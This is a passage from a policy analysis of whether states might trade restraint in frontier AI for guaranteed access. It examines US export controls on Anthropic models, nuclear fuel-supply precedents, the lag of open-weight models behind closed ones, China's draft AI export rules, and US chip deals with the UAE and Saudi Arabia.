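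The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Britons. In three earlier opinions, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as not subject to export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend them to it.

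An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Legal scholars disagreed about it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that giving someone access to a hosted model does not count as releasing technology.

Whatever the courts decide, the order faced few obstacles inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global. A forgoing state would therefore have to worry about a power that one department can use in an afternoon, without a vote or a public explanation. It might also worry about American domestic politics. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military use of its models, and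 Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

### How allies responded

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official called the idea of exempting another country "completely illogical", according to *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a report in the partisan outlet Human Events that relied on the New York Post. French President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, the Associated Press reported in Newsday.

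The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Nothing conclusive came of the meeting, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

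Europe had begun planning for this danger before the order. On June 3 the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package meant to attract €422 billion of investment in technology. But Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, noted that the Commission had not settled the financing, and that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. In Britain, a group of companies including the arms maker BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

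The suspension gave allies a reason to trust Washington less, but these plans will take years, and in the meantime Europe remains dependent on American technology. In late June the EU even joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, according to Brookings.

### American access rules since June

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model's broad launch on about July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models before general release. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carried the report, included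 a White House official's statement that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and said that it created no licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

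The US administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but then reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even a close ally's access therefore depends on decisions that Washington can change at will. A government considering a bargain would want published rules before it gave up anything.

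### The nuclear record on guaranteed fuel

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. After India's 1974 test, Congress cut off such exports to countries that refused full inspections. India objected that the United States could not rewrite an existing agreement. In 1980 the Senate allowed President Carter, by two votes, to send one more fuel shipment. In 1982 the two governments agreed on France as a replacement supplier, and China and Russia later took over.

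American supporters of the cutoff considered it a justified response to India's test. Indian officials replied that the plutonium had come from a different reactor and that Tarapur was already open to inspectors. With this dispute in mind, India negotiated American support for building a fuel reserve as part of its 2005–2008 nuclear deal with Washington, along with a promise that the United States would help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped.

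Iran once owned part of a foreign uranium supplier, which gave it a financial claim but no control over the product. In 1975 the Shah's government acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled nuclear contracts and stopped paying. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two countries settled the loan dispute in 1991, and Iran got its money back but no uranium. Iranian officials cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, though their account often leaves out Iran's own cancellations.

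The IAEA owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Its board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, backed by Warren Buffett. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to refuel one large power reactor.

A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply has failed, it cannot find fuel elsewhere, and it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with no unresolved compliance problem. The country pays the market price in advance. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA had to arrange transit through Russia and China. No country appears to have used the bank. This may be because the commercial market works, but the guarantee remains untested in a political crisis.

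Many developing countries had opposed earlier versions of the idea. In 2004 President Bush proposed reliable fuel supplies for states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and in 2006 six supplier countries offered a similar exchange. Critics saw these proposals as an attempt to weaken the right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposals would have created a second divide, between states that could make fuel and states that had to buy it. Buyers would also have had to rely on the same governments they feared would cut them off for political reasons.

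In 2009 developing countries on the IAEA board held up work on the proposals. The board approved the Kazakh bank the next year by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and three others abstaining. By then the plan stated that countries could use the bank without giving up their right to enrich. The IAEA therefore won support by dropping the condition that would have made the bank part of a nonproliferation bargain. An AI agreement could not drop that condition, because its suppliers would be offering access in exchange for restraint.

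### How much should suppliers be unable to take back?

Suppliers must be able to withdraw some access to punish a state that breaks the agreement, but if they can withdraw all of it, the state has little protection against bad faith. The earlier participation example helps show how much each side needs. Access was worth 100, the cutoff loss was 50, the side payment was 10 and the outside option was worth 70. The state refused to join when q, the chance that suppliers keep their promise, was 0.7.

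Now suppose that suppliers cannot take back a share k of the benefit. After a cutoff, the state keeps 100k and suffers a loss of only 50(1 − k). Joining is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × [100k − 50(1 − k)] + 10 = 65 + 45k,

so the state joins once k reaches one ninth. A cutoff would still cost it 150(1 − k), or about 133, compared with 150 if everything were revocable. But at q = 0.5, k has to be about 0.47, and the penalty falls to 80. The less a supplier's word is worth, the more of its power to punish it has to give up.

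This calculation assumes the guaranteed share is harmless, which is reasonable for a translation service but not for something a state could use to build a forbidden model.

### Weights and chips on the recipient's soil

Giving a state a copy of a model's weights removes the risk of a cutoff, but the supplier loses all control of the model. The supplier could instead run the model in a sealed data centre inside the country. The service would then survive a broken network connection, but the supplier could still switch the model off if its own government ordered it to.

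Escrow is a compromise. Software buyers sometimes pay a neutral agent to hold a program's source code and release it if the seller goes out of business. For an AI model, five custodians could each hold part of a decryption key, and any three of them together could unlock the model's weights. The supplier would lose all control over the weights once they were unlocked.

The custodians would first have to decide whether a cutoff was justified, perhaps while the supplier's government claimed a security reason it would not disclose. A 30-day waiting period would give them time to investigate, but the June suspension lasted only 18 days, so it would have ended before the waiting period did. The supplier would also have to keep depositing newer models, and would probably need its government's permission to do so abroad.

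Delivered chips are easier to guarantee because, unless they contain remote locks, nobody can recall them without the recipient's cooperation. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly stockpile advanced chips. The risk to the supplier depends on the size of the stockpile. Under the same assumptions as the earlier breakout calculation, a state with 1,000 H100 chips would need nearly eight years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but about four months to match the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

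Such a stockpile could still run many public services. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips, which are similar to H100s, generated about 14,800 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 160 billion tokens a day, or 160,000 for each of a million public employees. The real figure would be lower, because some chips would have to process users' requests instead of generating output. A modest reserve seems a good trade if the state also has a model it can run without the supplier's permission. But the chips would need replacing after several years, which would give the supplier back some influence.

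### Several suppliers or an international operator

Buying from several companies protects a state from one company's price rises or technical failures. If each of two suppliers has an independent 20 percent chance of cutting the state off, the chance that both do is 4 percent. But an American order could cover every American developer at once, so the state would need suppliers under different governments. France's role at Tarapur shows that a supplier under another government can serve as a replacement.

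Washington may resist this. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that warns partners not to join rival initiatives whose expectations conflict with its own. A frontier state would also be unable to punish a breach alone. If the United States stopped serving a state that had trained a forbidden model, China could take over the contract. The two countries would have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach and who decides.

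An international operator could run older models on its own chips and serve any member whose normal supply was cut off without good reason. Frontier states would no longer have sole control over access, and they would have to trust the operator to protect the model weights from theft. Unlike uranium, which remains usable for decades, a model may be out of date within a year, so the operator would need regular deliveries of newer models from the same suppliers it was meant to insure against. It might also have to follow American export rules if it used American chips and models.

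### Mutual dependence

A state that accepts restraint in exchange for access to AI can protect itself by controlling something its supplier needs, such as Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory chips. The United States would have to weigh the loss of these goods before cutting such a state off, even if the state had broken the agreement. This protection therefore also makes it harder for the United States to use sanctions.

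The protection would work slowly. A hospital would lose access to a hosted model immediately, but chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Brookings thinks mutual dependence should encourage restraint on all sides, but most countries have no comparable product to withhold.

### Hardware and legal commitments

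Chips could enforce some promises automatically. If a chip needs a regular digital licence and a renewal fails to arrive, it might stop working, which protects the supplier, or keep running approved models, which protects the recipient. If a chip of the second kind could also block large training runs, the recipient could keep its access without gaining much ability to build a frontier model. But the supplier could no longer stop ordinary use, including harmful use of an approved model.

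Aarne and Petrie warn that deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism could let the bloc that designed it restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They note longstanding speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. One remedy they propose is for rival states to develop the mechanism together. They suggest that using duplicate security processors from two blocs might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, but countries outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as the two did not collude.

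Companies can also make legal promises. After the American tariff announcements of April 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services, as RUSI describes. The pledge loses Microsoft some goodwill in Washington, but the government can still order a suspension. The service could also be down while the case continued, as Anthropic's models were in June.

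A commitment by the government would be stronger. Congress could require notice, published evidence and a court's approval before any department cut off a treaty member. Those requirements would somewhat limit the United States' ability to act quickly against a dangerous flaw, and a later Congress could repeal them, much as an act of Congress overrode the original supply agreement for Tarapur. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal and Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum are further reasons not to rely on a signature alone. A supplier government could back its promise with money held abroad that a forgoing state would receive after an unjustified cutoff, but a government expecting enormous gains from AI might accept the loss.

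A promise never to suspend access would be unwise, because some security flaws will need a fast response. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such flaws. An agreement could let a supplier withdraw its newest model at once but require it to keep an older one running until an independent panel had heard the case. Something close to this happened in June, when the Commerce Department's order named only two of Anthropic's models and left the rest available.

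## Do open-weight models undercut the offer?

A state that can download a model almost as good as the newest ones has little reason to give anything up for hosted access, because a supplier can offer it only the difference between that model and the newest ones. A threat to withdraw access is also weak, because the state would switch to the free model and lose only that difference. In the participation condition, open-weight models raise O, the best a state can do without signing.

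Price matters as well as capability. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek priced its open V4 models at about one-seventh the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Yadav argues that open models only need to be good enough for most business work, not to match the frontier, and that Chinese ones already are good enough. His argument seems right for a ministry that mostly translates documents and answers letters. It is less convincing for drug design or network defence, where the best model may find something the second-best misses.

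### How far behind are open models?

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

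A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The lag also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is now. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 368, but Kimi's lag would still be 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 500.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

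Estimates of the lag can differ greatly even for a single model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Yadav. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. The choice of test questions may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores.

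A second bias may make the gap look smaller than it is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the index it used scored Fable 5 as a deployed system, with an older model answering some requests, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate for demanding work, and six months or more seems safer for cybersecurity.

### What is a lag of a few months worth?

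A lag in months says little about value unless we know how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the value of the best available model doubles every year. If the newest model is worth 100 to a state, a free one three months behind is worth

100 ÷ 2^(3/12) ≈ 84,

so guaranteed access adds 16. With a six-month lag, the free model is worth about 71 and access adds 29. If the value quadruples every year instead, access adds 29 at three months and 50 at six.

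Nobody has measured this value directly, but Mozilla made a related calculation using data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that closed models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. This difference matters a great deal for a twelve-hour programming task but not for a one-hour task that both kinds of model can do.

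Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, describes the same pattern in the market. Once an open model can do a job, the price of that job collapses, but closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable jobs, and many people still pay for them. A promise of access therefore keeps some value as long as the frontier keeps advancing. If a worldwide halt froze the frontier but didn't stop open models, they could catch up, and hosted access would then be worth very little.

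### Running agents takes compute

Weights are free to copy, but a state needs chips to run them. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the risk consultancy AKE Group (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 such chips outside a monitored facility, too few to run even one copy of the model at that compression.

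Much of AI's economic value may come from running large numbers of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. A million agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need about 27,000 chips at the speed DeepSeek reported for its smaller model in 2025. Such a cluster might cost around a billion dollars, which South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could afford but most countries could not. The chips are also very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China.

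Suppliers therefore keep some leverage through compute, but they would have to offer chips or cloud capacity instead of access to a model. Chips are much harder to take back than model access, and a state cut off by one cloud supplier could rent capacity from any other company willing to run an open model.

### Unreleased models and a widening gap

All these lags measure how far open models trail closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A supplier could offer a state that agrees to restraint early use of such a model, which no open release can match.

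Governments want access to the best unreleased models. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026, Germany's central bank publicly called for European access, and a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access, according to Yadav. But the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to extend the model to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of compute. Since the US government refused access to a wider group of vetted defenders, it is unlikely to promise the country's best unreleased models to every state that signs a treaty.

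The lag could also grow. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies with the best private models and the most compute should benefit first. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies might also gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. Even a constant lag would matter more if progress accelerated. If the lag stayed at 4.4 months but the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every two months, closed models would handle tasks 4.6 times as long as open ones could.

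Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that open models have so far been catching up. The length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because some open developers use distillation to learn from closed models and so depend on having more capable models to learn from. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it also publishes findings that don't help its case, including that none of 16 notable open releases included the recipe for its training data.

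### China's draft export controls

The best open models are Chinese, so Beijing's policy matters more than anyone else's. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, invited public comments until November 15 and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies until a final catalogue takes effect.

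The draft distinguishes between ways of sharing a model. The commerce ministry explained them in an interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Form of sharing | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Exempt |
| New open-source release of a listed AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Use through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
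| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |

Some technologies would be banned from export altogether, including AI that generates malicious code by itself. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. The effect of these rules will depend largely on how officials apply them to general-purpose models, since the most capable ones can do both.

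For now, the draft looks favourable to open release. Days after it appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the announcement. But even an automatic licence would give the ministry an existing procedure to tighten if it changed its mind.

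Officials have considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, which predates the draft.

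Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes Beijing's support for open releases as a hedge against American export bans on computing hardware. Beijing would have less need for that hedge if Chinese companies obtained enough chips to sell hosted access worldwide. American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could also reduce releases by leaving the companies with less compute to train new models.

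The draft also promises easier exports for members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization when they cooperate on capacity building or share technology. China launched the organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. Preferential access is one part of a nonproliferation bargain, but the ministry did not ask members to give up frontier AI in return.

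### Protection for a state that signs

Open models also make it safer to sign. In the earlier hold-up example, access was worth 100 to a state, its own programme was worth 70, and restarting that programme after a cutoff would be worth only 20. Ignoring the price, the state should join if

100q + 20(1 − q) ≥ 70,

where q is the chance that suppliers keep their promise. It therefore needs q to be at least 0.625.

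Now add a free model worth 84. The state no longer gains much from its own weaker programme, so it gives up little by closing it. After a cutoff it can go back to the free model, perhaps losing 4 in the disruption. It should join if

100q + 80(1 − q) ≥ 84,

which requires q to be only 0.2. A state that would have refused because it doubted Washington's word might now accept. But a cutoff would cost it 20 instead of 80, so the supplier has lost three-quarters of its power to punish a breach. The most the state would pay for perfectly reliable access also falls, from 30 to 16.

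For this reason, Brookings recommends that middle powers keep open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback will become less useful over time if developers stop releasing new ones. If closed models keep improving at the rate Mozilla measured, in a year they will handle tasks 4.5 times as long as they do now. Yadav adds that a published model may contain hidden flaws or a deliberate backdoor, because its training data and methods usually remain secret. A state that uses one to avoid depending on a supplier will still depend on a model it cannot fully inspect.

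The safety problem is more serious. Anyone who can download a model, including groups that no treaty binds, can remove its safeguards. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded against six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that autumn, even Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered how dangerous open models are.

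If an agreement lets the United States and China keep developing frontier AI and does not restrict open-weight releases, every other country could have most of the dangerous capabilities of frontier models within a few months. Restraint by the other states would then do very little to stop those capabilities from spreading. It might still reduce the number of governments competing to build more advanced systems, which matters if the main fear is superintelligence rather than misuse of existing models.

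### What would an agreement have to decide?

Negotiators would need to set a level of capability above which developers could not publish weights. Training compute is the easiest measure to write down. A January 2025 US export rule, since rescinded, used it to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not control open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains. A bargain would have to cover open-weight models. It would also need capability tests, because a small model trained on a stronger one's answers could fall below any compute limit.

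A ban on releasing open-weight models would have to bind both frontier states. By Raschka's figures, an American ban alone would barely change what any state could get without joining the agreement, because the best Chinese open model is ahead of the best American one. If only China stopped releasing them, open models' lag behind the frontier would roughly double, from three months to six. Neither ban would affect models that people have already downloaded.

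A compulsory delay may be more realistic than a ban. If developers waited a year before publishing, the lag Mozilla measured would grow from 4.4 months to about 16. At the current rate of progress, closed models would then handle tasks about eight times as long as open ones, and hosted access would again be worth bargaining for. But forgoing states would lose something they now get free and get it back with conditions attached. Frontier states could make this fairer by promising to publish older models on a schedule, once particular defences were in place. Those models would give members a minimum level of AI that no supplier could withdraw.

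Any such rule would meet wide opposition. Chinese companies use open models to win customers abroad, and American companies such as Amazon have begun to compete with them. Governments that worry about being cut off would lose their best protection. Mozilla's report describes people who depend on open AI, including a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones. A limit that applied only near the frontier would not affect these small models, but their users may doubt that it would stay that narrow.

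Kimi K3's release in July revived calls in Washington to restrict open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the American government considered a ban and decided against it. A ban would probably bring customers to Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their best models private, so opponents could easily present it as protection for two American companies.

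## What have deals trading chips for security commitments achieved?

A government that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and American companies design most of the best chips. Since 2024 the United States has used its control over chip exports to obtain promises from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil-rich states that want large AI industries. They and their companies have promised to invest in the United States and to protect against Chinese access, but neither state appears to have promised to stay away from frontier AI.

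### Microsoft and G42

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023 because officials feared the chips would end up in China. G42, the UAE's main AI company, was an obvious worry. It had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The partnership depended largely on G42's promise to end its ties with Huawei, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company could seek penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms, so a private contract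 served some of the functions of a treaty.

The chips reached the UAE slowly. President Biden's officials issued some export licences towards the end of his term, and Microsoft obtained more in September 2025 under tighter safeguards. The September licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, a chip from 2020, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. Microsoft planned to send Nvidia's newer GB300s, about 7,500 of which have the same computing power.

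G42's promise about Huawei is the clearest concession any recipient has made, but it is unclear how fully the company kept it. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may still have worried the State Department when it considered later exports.

### The tiered chip rule of January 2025

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend this kind of exchange to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other states under US arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Israel, could import about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027.

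A government in this middle tier could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy. A company based there could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict security standards. This resembled a general bargain, with more chips offered for better behaviour, but it did not require anyone to forgo frontier AI. Nor would the basic quota have prevented frontier development. Under the breakout assumptions used earlier, a developer that controlled all 50,000 chips in that quota could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days.

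On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so we cannot know how many governments would have accepted its terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that one part of the rule, a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, was still in the regulations in July 2026, although the department enforced it only for certain countries and companies. A later administration could start enforcing it again without new legislation.

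### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia received

That same week President Trump toured the Gulf, and the United States agreed to let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 would get a fifth of them. The deal centred on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. In return, the UAE promised matching investment in American data centres, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

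Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion of investment and later raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain for his company xAI (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

The licences were much smaller. The first Emirati permits under the deal, in autumn 2025, covered American companies with data centres in the country but left out G42. On November 19 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That was about a third of what G42 had wanted each year and 6 percent of what Humain had announced. According to Just Security, the department reportedly approved sales only after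 pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Holding back chips gave Washington leverage, and it used some of it to get investment.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 500,000 chips a year; a 5 GW campus | 600,000 chips over three years; a 500 MW site with xAI |
| Main commitments | Matching investment in US data centres; controls to stop diversion of technology | Investment in the US; security and reporting by Humain |
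| Licences | 60,400 A100-equivalents for Microsoft; up to 35,000 GB300s for G42; no licence needed by approved buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Known deliveries | A first batch for G42 by May 2026, size unpublished | Some Nvidia chips from December 2025; AMD systems running by August 2026 |

Other Emirati buyers have also received chips. In August 2026, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported a 16,000-chip deployment by Aleria, nearly half the size of G42's original licence. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promised the first 500 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

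Humain's plans have become more modest. In October it announced about 27,000 Nvidia chips, drawing up to 84 MW, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026. In November it signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million. One pays for chips that draw 25 MW, and the other for power connections that could serve 1 GW (Nexithon Technologies, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026).

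### How the war with Iran changed the deals

Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE soon after the war began in February 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate site in a video.

Before the war, a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's analysts calculated that returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and added insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Still, satellite images suggested that work at Stargate UAE was continuing, and in October Nvidia said that its plans in the region "have not changed" (Combs (2026),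 in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

The war also strengthened the UAE's case for access to American chips. On July 10 the Commerce Department upgraded the country's export status, citing its help in the American campaign against Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

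The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners. The UAE also repeated its promise of matching investment. But Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession over China or Russia. It also said the upgrade ended the conditions in earlier export licences, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres.

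The US government addressed remote use separately. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The UAE's exemptions do not override American controls on how buyers use chips, so the new rule should also cover Emirati data centres if the Commerce Department treats it as one of those controls.

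Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips.

### Did any recipient give up frontier AI?

None of the published terms requires G42, Humain or their governments to refrain from training frontier models, and there is no sign that Washington asked them to. Their licences were large enough to make the question a practical one. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 35,000 of them match about 87,500 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take

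10²⁶ ÷ (87,500 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9×10⁶ seconds,

or about 33 days. That is the training threshold Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer. One such run would not put G42 level with OpenAI, which has far more chips and researchers, but it is what a nonproliferation agreement would presumably forbid.

Both countries continue to develop AI models. Humain has built an Arabic model called Allam and sells products such as Humain Chat (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). In September 2025, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, set up a joint laboratory to develop next-generation AI models and robots (The National, *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership*, 2025). When G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs,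 *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026).

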